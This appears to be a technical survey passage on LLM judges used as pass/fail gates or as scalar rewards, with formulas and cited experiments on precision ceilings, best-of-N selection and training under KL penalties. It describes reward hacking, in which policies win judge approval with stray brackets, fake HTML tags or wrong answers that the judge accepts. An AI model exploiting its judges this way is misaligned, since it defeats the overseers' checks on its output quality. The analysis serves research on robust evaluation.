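# LLM judges as hard constraints and as rewards under optimization pressure

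## The two roles of a judge, and what each could change

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output with a score or a pass/fail verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and a context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and returns a score, a ranking or a choice among the samples. Developers use judges to benchmark finished models and also during training, where each verdict affects which outputs the model will produce later.

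The demand for LLM judges comes from tasks that no program can check. Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-reward outputs more likely, and its clearest successes have come in mathematics and coding, where a script can compare a final answer with the known one or run a set of tests. For questions in medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had one language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question and another judge the answers against them. The older approach to such tasks is a reward model fitted to human comparisons between answers, which, according to the same paper, tends to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced such models with a rubric-guided judge for its hard-to-verify tasks, and the same network serves as the judge and as the model in training. *Thomson* (2026) uses judges for open-ended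 qualities and exact checks wherever a program can settle the outcome. Training with a judge depends strongly on the judge's quality as a verifier, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

Researchers treat the model in training, called the policy, as a distribution over outputs, which means that for a given prompt it produces some answers often and others almost never. Training, sampling and search all shift that distribution towards outputs that score better on the evaluation signal, and optimization pressure is the strength of that shift. A judge can act as a reward or as a gate. As a reward, it supplies a single number that the optimizer tries to raise, and a higher number always counts for more. As a gate, it passes or fails each output while the optimizer raises something else. An output that fails earns no credit, or the system discards it, whatever its other merits.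 Whether policies exploit the judge differently in the two roles is an open question. No published study appears to have tested one judge in both roles against the same policy with the same budget, so the evidence has to come from experiments that vary something similar to the judge's role.

### One answer written five ways

In one prompt from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training for clinical consultation, a parent writes that their baby has a fever. Given the prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, a judge assigns a safety score $S$ and a helpfulness score $H$, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy can give three answers, with invented scores. A cautious answer says little beyond "see a doctor" ($S = 0.95$, $H = 0.40$). A balanced one names the warning signs and explains home care ($S = 0.75$, $H = 0.80$). A detailed one covers everything except when to seek urgent care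 ($S = 0.50$, $H = 1.00$).

The simplest arrangement asks the judge for one overall number $J$ and makes it the whole reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,J(x,y)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and over the answers that the policy $\pi$ gives. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way, on a rating from 1 to 10 that they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. How much safety the judge trades for helpfulness inside that number is nowhere written down.

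A weighted sum puts the trade on paper:

$$R = w_S\,S + w_H\,H$$

With equal weights, the balanced answer scores 0.775 and the detailed one 0.75. With weights of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on helpfulness, the detailed answer scores higher, although it leaves out the most important advice. Making up for a failed criterion by scoring on others is called compensation. Published medical rewards allow it too. In *MedUPS* (2026), a judge gives each answer separate marks from 0 to 2 for correctness, specificity, grounding and completeness, and the reward adds the marks with weights of 3, 1, 2 and 1. An answer that invents findings and gets 0 for grounding can still score 10 of the 14 points. The developers chose the weights in advance and did not test others.

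A gate turns the safety score into a verdict $V$, which is 1 if $S$ reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and pays for helpfulness only where the verdict is 1:

$$R = V \cdot H, \qquad V = \mathbf{1}[\,S \ge \tau\,]$$

At a threshold of $\tau = 0.70$ the detailed answer earns nothing and the balanced one wins. This gate is also a veto, meaning that it can only remove credit and never adds any for passing: a safe answer that helps nobody still earns zero. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, built a training method at Meta on the same idea. They maximise a reward model's score $r$ subject to

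$$\Pr[\,(x,y) \in \Sigma\,] \ge 1, \qquad \Sigma = \Sigma_1 \cap \dots \cap \Sigma_M$$

where each $\Sigma_k$ contains the prompt–answer pairs that satisfy one constraint. A rule-based script or an LLM judge checks each constraint, and an answer that fails any one of them counts as a violation. Hybrids exist as well. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models that answer questions about images, gives weighted partial credit for ordinary criteria but lets a confirmed "pitfall" veto that credit.

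An expected-cost constraint is looser than a gate. It sets a limit $d$ on the average cost over all outputs, which single outputs may exceed:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[H] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad C = 1 - V$$

With $d = 0.05$, one answer in twenty may fail the safety check. A policy that gives the detailed answer 5% of the time and the balanced one otherwise meets the limit and averages 0.81 for helpfulness, slightly better than the gate allows. Optimizers usually handle such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight that rises while the policy violates the limit and falls once it complies. The cost often comes from a trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) follows the earlier Safe RLHF in fitting one model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. If $d$ is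 zero and the cost is pass/fail, the average limit becomes a gate, which is the case Xu and colleagues formulate.

Strict priority puts safety first and lets helpfulness break ties:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_S}\ \mathbb{E}[H], \qquad \Pi_S = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[S]$$

Under strict priority, the cautious answer wins, since a hundredth of a point of safety outweighs any amount of help. *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness before helpfulness in this way, but only approximates the ordering, because fully optimizing harmlessness before turning to helpfulness is infeasible for a language model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) illustrates an objection in principle with a robot under a strict rule against killing, which might never be allowed to drive a car because driving carries some risk of a fatal accident. If the judge gives graded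 scores, strict priority differs from a gate because the optimizer keeps raising the safety score for as long as it can. This puts the judge under more pressure than a weighted sum does.

### Who holds the gate, and what pays behind it

In a system with a gate, the judge can either be the gate or supply the score that the gate controls. In the formula $V \cdot H$, the judge is the gate, and a dangerous answer that gets past it receives the full reward for helpfulness. In $R = T \cdot J$, a more trusted check $T$ is the gate, and the judge's score $J$ counts only when an answer passes the check. A policy that fools this judge can gain reward only on answers that pass $T$.

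Several published "gates" are of this trusted kind. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, pay for a secondary quality such as brevity only if the answer matches the known solution or the program passes its tests. In their experiments a correct answer earns one half, a correct and brief one earns 1, and everything else earns zero. (This gate is not a veto, since passing it pays.) The secondary signals there are simple synthetic rules, with no LLM judge involved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states the general rule as

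$$R = R_{\text{goal}} + g(R_{\text{goal}})\,(R_{\text{aux1}} + R_{\text{aux2}} + \dots)$$

where $g$ is close to zero for a wrong answer and opens for a right one. An actual judge sits behind a check in *AgentTune* (2026), software for training agents that use tools: a fixed rule cuts any judge score to at most 0.2 if the answer shares no vocabulary with the documents that the agent retrieved. That is a crude check, and some overlap is enough to escape it. Good results from a trusted gate are in any case results about the check. They do not carry over to a judge in the gatekeeper's place.

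A pass/fail verdict can also be the only thing that pays. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, write the usual judge reward for a single criterion as

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,z = \text{True}\,]$$

where $z$ is the judge's one-word decision and $w$ the credit for meeting the criterion. Each answer faces a gate, yet the optimizer has nothing else to maximise behind it. The average reward is $w$ times the pass rate, so training pushes up the pass rate itself, and the verdict is a gate and a reward at once. Nor does a yes/no question guarantee a yes/no reward. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked judges whether a solution's final answer was correct, Yes or No, and then rewarded the policy with a number between 0 and 1 that grew with the judge's leaning towards Yes. That is a scalar reward, whatever the prompt looks like.

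### Errors, and what training does with them

A false positive is a bad output that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. A false positive can look ordinary. In one of Wang's examples, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy's answer gets each number right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer with a score of 0.82.

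The false positive rate $f$ is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts. Anyone who relies on a gate will care more about the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted outputs that are good. If a fraction $p$ of outputs is good and the judge accepts good ones at rate $t$, then, following the analysis in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

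A judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. When 60% of a policy's answers are good, 93% of the accepted answers are good. That share falls to 50% when only 10% of the policy's answers are good.

False acceptances and false rejections rarely do equal harm. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search for olympiad proofs that accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are favorable. In this search, a false rejection only causes a delay, because the proof stays in the pool for further work. Relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 raised the false-accept rate from about 1% to 17%.

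A judge also has no fixed false positive rate, since the rate depends on which bad outputs the policy produces. In one of Wang's settings, with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a judge of 3 billion, the judge accepted about 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% after a hundred or more steps. But when *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a judge's probability estimates, the judge accepted 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout training.

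The general name for this problem is reward hacking. Training optimizes a proxy, a reward that can be computed, instead of the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compression, in which very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. A slightly wider term, judge exploitation, is useful for judges and means that the judge's approval rises while true quality stays flat or falls. The exploits can be quite crude. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the policy learned to win high marks from a small judge with superfluous brackets and invented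 HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

Much of the evidence comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the method computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

from the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s_r$. Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Only the comparison within the group counts. If three of eight answers pass a test and five fail, with rewards of 1 and 0, the passing ones get about +1.29 and the others about −0.77. Pay 100 for a pass instead of 1 and these numbers do not change. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

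### What should change when a score becomes a gate

Five predictions follow.

A gate should remove the incentive to raise the safety score above the threshold. Under a scalar reward, moving the score from 0.75 to 0.99 increases the reward, whether the gain comes from better advice or from phrases that the judge happens to score highly. Behind a gate at 0.70, the same move adds no reward. This prediction holds most clearly for a judge that always returns the same verdict on the same answer. Real judges vary from run to run, which *Thomson* treats as a source of noise in the reward. An answer well above the threshold therefore passes more reliably than one right at it, so some incentive to raise the score remains.

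The judge's false positives should remain exploitable. $V \cdot H$ does not distinguish a good answer that passes from a bad one that passes, and a policy below the threshold gains as much by fooling the judge as by improving. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but if the system picks at random among those that pass, its success rate cannot exceed the precision of acceptance, which is the share of accepted answers that are good.

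A gate should stop success on one criterion from making up for failure on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a policy trained on a weighted sum answered the fever prompt with 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria physicians had written for it. If $q_i$ is 1 when criterion $i$ holds and 0 when it does not, a gate over several criteria bases the reward on the product $\prod_i q_i$, which is zero if any criterion fails. This prevents compensation only among criteria inside the same gate. The paper's method divides criteria into two to five groups, requires all the criteria in a group to hold, and then adds up the groups, so one group can still make up for another.

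Optimization pressure should shift to whatever the optimizer maximises among the answers that pass the gate. In the example, that is helpfulness, which becomes a scalar reward and has all the weaknesses of one. The pressure may also push the policy toward answers that the gate wrongly passes. If unsafe answers tend to look more helpful because they are confident and leave out warnings, the most helpful-looking answer among those that pass is more likely than average to be a false positive. Engineers know this problem from learned constraints, which are models fitted to data and used in place of the true admissibility condition. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) found that a safety margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions an optimizer returned. The experiment did not include an LLM judge, but a judge used as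 a gate is also a learned constraint.

Finally, a gate probably gives a sparser learning signal. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) advises against collapsing partial credit into a binary result because GRPO needs rewards to differ within a group. Suppose that a policy passes the safety gate one time in twenty and writes eight answers per prompt. All eight fail in about 66% of groups, and those groups provide no signal about how to become safer. Later, when nearly every answer passes, a verdict used as the only reward again provides little signal, whereas under $V \cdot H$ the helpfulness scores still differ between answers.

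## Choosing among samples: pass/fail acceptance against the highest score

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure to a judge involves no training. A fixed model writes $N$ answers to the same task, and the system submits one of them. The judge acts as a gate if the system picks at random among the answers that pass, and as a score if the system submits the highest-scoring answer. Because the verdicts don't change the model, we can work out much of the comparison with basic probability theory.

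### A random answer among those that pass

For a single task, let $p$, $t$ and $f$ be, as before, the share of correct answers and the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong ones. One attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $a$, and accepted with probability $s$:

$$a = tp, \qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the success rate from these two numbers under one assumption: given the task, the attempts are independent of each other. Picking at random among the accepted answers amounts to shuffling all $N$ answers and taking the first one that passes. For that answer to be the $k$-th and also correct, the judge must reject $k-1$ answers and then accept a correct one, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding up over $k$ gives

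$$P_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-s)^{k-1} a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. (If no answer passes, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.) The factor $a/s$ is the precision of acceptance, which does not depend on $N$.

With $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, $a = 0.27$, $s = 0.34$ and the ceiling $a/s$ is 0.79. Four attempts give a success rate of 0.64, and sixteen bring it within a fraction of a percentage point of the ceiling. With more attempts, about one submission in five is still wrong.

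The independence assumption fails if the model repeats itself. A hundred near-copies of one wrong answer are closer to one attempt than to a hundred, and the paper warns that its formulas may be biased for this reason, especially at large $N$. The assumption also covers only attempts at a single task, so the formula must be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. For example, on 128 problems sampled from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts are correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

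### The highest score

For the other rule, sort the judge's scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let $r_b$ be the probability that an attempt lands in bin $b$, $c_b$ the probability that it lands there and is correct, and $R_b$ the probability that it lands in bin $b$ or below. The best of $N$ attempts is in bin $b$ if all of them land in $b$ or below, but not all of them below $b$. This happens with probability $R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N$, and if the system breaks ties at random,

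$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right)\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

As $N$ grows, the probability that the selected answer comes from the top bin approaches 1, and the success rate converges to the precision in that bin. The judge's ability to sort ordinary answers therefore has less and less effect on the success rate.

To continue the example, suppose the judge sorts answers into three bins: rejected, accepted, and accepted with the top mark. It gives the top mark to 2% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and still accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones overall. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct and 700 are wrong, so 6 correct answers and 7 wrong ones get the top mark. Precision is therefore 0.46 among answers with the top mark and 0.81 among the other accepted answers.

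This has little effect with few attempts. At $N = 4$, only 5% of pools contain a top mark, and choosing the highest-scoring answer succeeds 65% of the time. The success rate peaks at about 75% around eleven attempts and then declines. At $N = 256$, almost every pool contains a top mark and the success rate has fallen to 47%, even though a correct answer is twice as likely as a wrong one to get the top mark.

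If the judge gives the top mark to 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 1%, the order reverses, because the limit rises to 0.90, well above what the gate can reach.

| Attempts | Random accepted answer | Highest score, top mark to 1% of wrong answers | Highest score, top mark to 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
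| 64 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Neither pass/fail acceptance nor choosing the highest score is better in general. The two judges in the table have the same true and false acceptance rates, so a developer who measured only those rates could not tell which rule to use. The better choice depends on the outputs at the top of the scoring scale, about one attempt in a hundred.

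The gate's ceiling of 0.79 also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, compared taking the highest score with rejection sampling, in which the system keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. Their analysis rests on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. If $m$ is the slope of that curve at its strictest end, both methods converge to the same accuracy as the threshold tightens and $N$ grows:

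$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)}$$

In the example, $m$ is 2 for the first judge and 20 for the second, which again gives 0.46 and 0.90. A gate that accepts only top scores is as vulnerable to errors in those scores as selecting the highest score is. A moderate threshold protects the first system because it ignores differences between high scores, and those differences are misleading in that system.

Dorner and colleagues prove under weak assumptions that rejection sampling beats taking the highest score when both methods use the same average number of samples. Their experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems support this result. At the original threshold in the example, rejection sampling needs an average of $1/s$ samples, or about three. In practice, however, developers can control the sampling budget only indirectly, through the threshold, and the draws are hard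 to run in parallel.

They also prove that accuracy at large budgets can't be reliably predicted from accuracy at small ones. For any accuracy curve up to a given budget, some scoring functions that match it exactly end at zero accuracy as the budget grows, and others end at perfect accuracy. On one grade-school arithmetic question, two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small budgets but very different accuracy at larger ones. A pilot with four or eight samples per task can therefore lead to choosing the wrong role for the judge.

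### What real judges do

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compares the two roles using one judge. It draws on public records of a software agent's attempts at 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, with 22 attempts per issue. The judge, a language model, had estimated the probability that each patch was right. Submitting the patch with the highest probability beat the best of three fixed thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with sixteen.

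In a direct test on fixed pools, with the same judge, agent and number of attempts, choosing the highest score did better than pass/fail acceptance. There is no equivalent test in which the model learns from the verdicts. Sixteen attempts is also a mild search, since the decline in the worked example becomes severe only well beyond that number. The scoring rule also puts pass/fail acceptance at a disadvantage, because an issue counts as a failure if no patch passes, while choosing the highest score always yields a submission. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt.

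The same paper got opposite results on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the answers. The score came from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one number, and the gate used pass/fail verdicts from eight LLM judges. On MATH-500, choosing the highest Weaver score gave a correct answer 86 to 93% of the time for pools of 4 to 64 answers, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge call. The comparison changes the verifier as well as its role, so the differences cannot be attributed to scoring or gating alone. They do show that a scorer that works well on one kind of question can work poorly on another.

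Whether a gate looks good also depends on how much harm a wrong submission does. A system that always submits the highest-scoring answer will submit the least bad one when every answer is bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studied this with a reward model for the sentiment of film reviews, trained on human choices. Ordinary preference data record only which answer is better, but here annotators could also reject every answer on offer. This gives the model's scores a zero point, above which an answer counts as acceptable for its prompt. When the system always submitted the highest-scoring answer, the number of unacceptable submissions more than doubled between $N = 1$ and $N = 32$. A version that checked small batches in turn, and submitted nothing unless an answer cleared a calibrated threshold, cut unacceptable submissions by 70%. The judge was a small learned model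 on a narrow task, but the reason for the improvement is general, since a threshold lets a system submit nothing when no answer is good enough.

### Asking the judge again

An obvious repair for an unreliable gate is to ask several times and take the majority. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* works out when this backfires. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the rates at which a majority of $k$ calls accepts correct and wrong answers. Going from one call to $k$ calls lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

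$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

or in words, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. If the calls made independent mistakes and most of them were right, voting would cancel the mistakes out. But an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, and tends to fool other judges too. In the paper's invented example, 60% of wrong answers each persuade three calls out of four, and the rest persuade one in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. A large majority vote accepts 60%, since every answer in the persuasive group now passes. If the verdicts on correct answers never vary and the model solves the task 40% of the time, the ceiling drops from 0.56 to 0.50.

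The eight LLM judges came close to this on MATH-500, where at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Moving from one call to a majority of nine, each to a judge drawn at random, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The proportional increase was about twice as large for wrong answers. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average and the success rate barely changed, even though nine calls cost nine times as much as one. The judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points at $N = 64$.

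### Why late acceptances are often false

Precision falls as $p$ falls, so a judge with fixed error rates is less trustworthy on hard tasks. Because nobody knows a task's $p$ in advance, a long run of rejections before the first acceptance is evidence that $p$ is low. If $p$ were known, the run would not change the chance that the acceptance is correct, since each attempt is independent. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mining or Synthesis?* that if an answer first passes after $N$ attempts, the expected chance that the acceptance is false rises with $N$. They also grouped mathematics prompts by how many attempts it took to pass the verifier, and had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% where it took two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Many of the rejected answers were lucky guesses, with the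 right final answer but broken reasoning.

Two LLM judges regraded the same answers. Both found the upward trend, but one caught about half as many false acceptances as the experts did, and the other caught about a quarter as many. An audit by LLM judges would therefore have made the gate look much safer than it was.

The effect matters when developers train on accepted answers, because a larger sampling budget adds those late acceptances to the data. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The model averaged 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks with 2 samples per prompt and 20.7 with 16, even though 16 samples produced three times as many pairs. False acceptances may not be the only cause, because Rao and colleagues also argue that answers from the far tail of the model's distribution are harder to learn from even when they are correct.

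Earlier work on code had already shown that resampling against an imperfect pass/fail test has a limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the limited unit tests of two programming benchmarks to accept solutions and much larger test suites to check whether they were correct. If the share of a weak model's accepted solutions that are correct is lower than a strong model's accuracy on one attempt, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. Several models were in that position relative to GPT-4o. The share of incorrect solutions among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were solved early and the hard ones were left. When a correct solution earned one point and an incorrect one lost four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even if computation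 was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

Their "false positive rate" is the share of passing solutions that are wrong, whereas $f$ is the share of wrong solutions that pass, and one can rise while the other falls. On the same kind of programming tasks, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that $f$ was 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are harder for a small test suite to catch, but it makes fewer of them, so its passing solutions can still be more reliable than a weak model's.

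Unlike a fixed test, a verifier that outputs a score has a threshold that can be adjusted for each model. In the paper's experiments with a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when the threshold was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A judge used for pass/fail acceptance will therefore probably need recalibration as the model it checks improves.

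### From a fixed pool to a trained policy

Training replaces the fixed pool with a policy that can shift towards whatever the judge accepts. Many training methods restrain the shift with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy $\pi_0$ that it started as. With a pass/fail verdict $V$ as the only reward, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

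where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can represent any distribution, the optimum has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{V(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the relative weight of every accepted answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct. In the worked example, $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 55 and raises the acceptance rate from 34% to 97%, but the accepted answers are still 79% correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base policy conditioned on acceptance, with the rejected answers removed and the rest scaled up. Rejection sampling draws from the same distribution, as Dorner and colleagues also prove. Ideal training against a gate therefore has the same ceiling, $a/s$, as picking at random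 among the accepted answers in a very large pool.

If a graded score replaces $V$, the probabilities of higher-scoring outputs are multiplied by larger factors. At small $\beta$ the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. This is the training counterpart of choosing the sample with the highest score, and it depends in the same way on how well the judge scores those outputs.

The inherited precision holds for each task separately, but the average over tasks can still get worse. For example, if the model solves an easy task 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, the earlier precision figures imply that the same judge's acceptances are false 7% of the time on the easy task and 50% on the hard one. Before training, most acceptances come from the easy task, and 17% of all acceptances are false. After training, nearly every answer passes on both tasks, so the hard one counts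 equally and the overall share rises to 28%, even though neither task has become less reliable. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) calculated a drift of this kind of about 6 percentage points in a small model where they could compute every probability exactly.

Without the KL penalty the argument for $a/s$ disappears. Any policy that produces only accepted answers earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it keeps the base policy's mixture, gives one correct answer every time or gives one false positive every time. The reward is silent on the choice between them, so precision can end up anywhere from 0 to 1. (A second objective behind the gate would break the tie, in favour of whichever accepted answers it ranks highest.)

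A weak penalty may not help much either, because real policies cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy language of three-token sequences, where the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last. Its simplest way to pass reliably is to repeat one token. As the penalty weakened, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and then on just one of them. It abandoned six other valid sequences that carry almost half the probability in the conditioned base policy. The verifier in this experiment accepted only valid sequences, but with an imperfect judge, a policy that collapses onto a single accepted answer is either always right on that task or always wrong.

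Li and colleagues tested which accepted answers prevail in ordinary training. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier was a program that accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were false. When the program accepted a different wrong number for each problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong number for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, although the runs varied widely and the median was slightly below the starting level. Under GRPO, the share fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second.

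This happens because the problems share the network's parameters, so an update that makes a wrong number more likely on one problem also makes it more likely on others. Training lowers that probability again on problems where the verifier rejects the number, but nothing lowers it if the verifier accepts the number on every problem. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the drift no longer depended on how many problems shared the error. The direction of the drift did depend on the learning rate, and large steps amplified even the isolated errors.

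LLM judges have weaknesses that work on many prompts, though they are very different from a program that accepts planted errors. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that some judges accept stray symbols or a generic opening line in place of an answer. The false positive rate alone is not enough to detect this danger. In one test, they planted an error that worked everywhere alongside scattered errors, then compared two repairs to the verifier that each removed the same number of wrong acceptances. Removing the error that worked everywhere left the trained model with 99% true accuracy, while removing the scattered errors left it with 91%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the training curves would not have revealed which repair had worked.

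## When something else is maximised behind a learned constraint

An optimizer that maximises helpfulness or speed, or minimises cost, under a learned constraint tends to find the constraint's errors even though the constraint's score is not part of its objective.

A search for the best option that a learned constraint accepts tends to be drawn to places where the constraint is too lenient. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, by Thind, Liang and colleagues, includes a test problem in which an engineer wants the cheapest pipes for a city's water network that still keep a minimum pressure at every junction. Thinner pipes cost less but lower the pressure. Because an accurate simulation is slow, the engineer fits a model to a sample of simulated designs and searches for the cheapest design that the model accepts. Where the model underestimates the pressure, it rules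 out some sound designs, and the search settles on another. Where it overestimates the pressure, it accepts pipes that are too thin, and the search is drawn to these because they cost less than the sound designs around them. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, by Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), makes the same point about optimization algorithms in general, which can systematically exploit even small errors in a learned constraint because they look for extreme points.

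Arbital's AI alignment article *Nearest unblocked strategy* described a similar problem earlier. It imagines an AI that maximises human happiness and plans to give people heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for heroin, the best remaining plan is to give people cocaine. After each new penalty, the search settles on the most similar plan that the penalties miss. The argument assumes that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans, and that the designers cannot define exactly what they want. A commenter replied that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed", so nobody was likely to build such a design. Gated rewards such as $V \cdot H$ come fairly close to it, although an LLM judge can reject bad outputs that no list mentions.

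### A margin that holds for random inputs

Thind and colleagues study an optimizer that solves

$$\min_x\ c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat h(x) + \hat q \le 0$$

where $c$ is the cost. A design $x$ is truly feasible if $h(x) \le 0$, but only the slow simulation can compute $h$. The learned model $\hat h$ stands in for it, and the margin $\hat q$ is meant to absorb the model's errors. To set the margin, the engineer simulates a fresh random sample of designs, records the error $h - \hat h$ for each, and chooses $\hat q$ so that about 90% of the errors are no larger. This method is called split conformal prediction. It guarantees that the padded model covers a new random design about 90% of the time, meaning that $h(x) \le \hat h(x) + \hat q$.

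The guarantee requires the new design to come from the same distribution as the sample. A design that the optimizer returns does not, because the objective picked it out, often from the very edge of the accepted region, where $\hat h(x) + \hat q = 0$. On that edge, a design is feasible exactly when the padded model covers it, so any loss of coverage there is a violation. Thind and colleagues define the selected risk as the probability that the returned design is infeasible:

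$$R = \Pr_{c}\,[\,h(x^*(c)) > 0\,]$$

Here $x^*(c)$ is the design returned for the cost $c$. The probability is over costs because one learned constraint is typically used in many optimizations with different prices or demands.

They prove that coverage on random inputs places no limit on the selected risk. Their example takes place in a square, where a decision is a pair $(u, v)$ of numbers between 0 and 1 and random inputs are spread evenly. A decision is truly feasible if $u + v \le 1$. The learned model ignores $u$:

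$$h = u + v - 1, \qquad \hat h = v - 1$$

The error $h - \hat h$ is therefore $u$. With a large calibration sample and a 90% target, the margin is about 0.9, because 90% of random points have $u \le 0.9$. Coverage on random points is exactly what the method guarantees. With this margin, the optimizer can choose any $u$ but must keep $v \le 0.1$.

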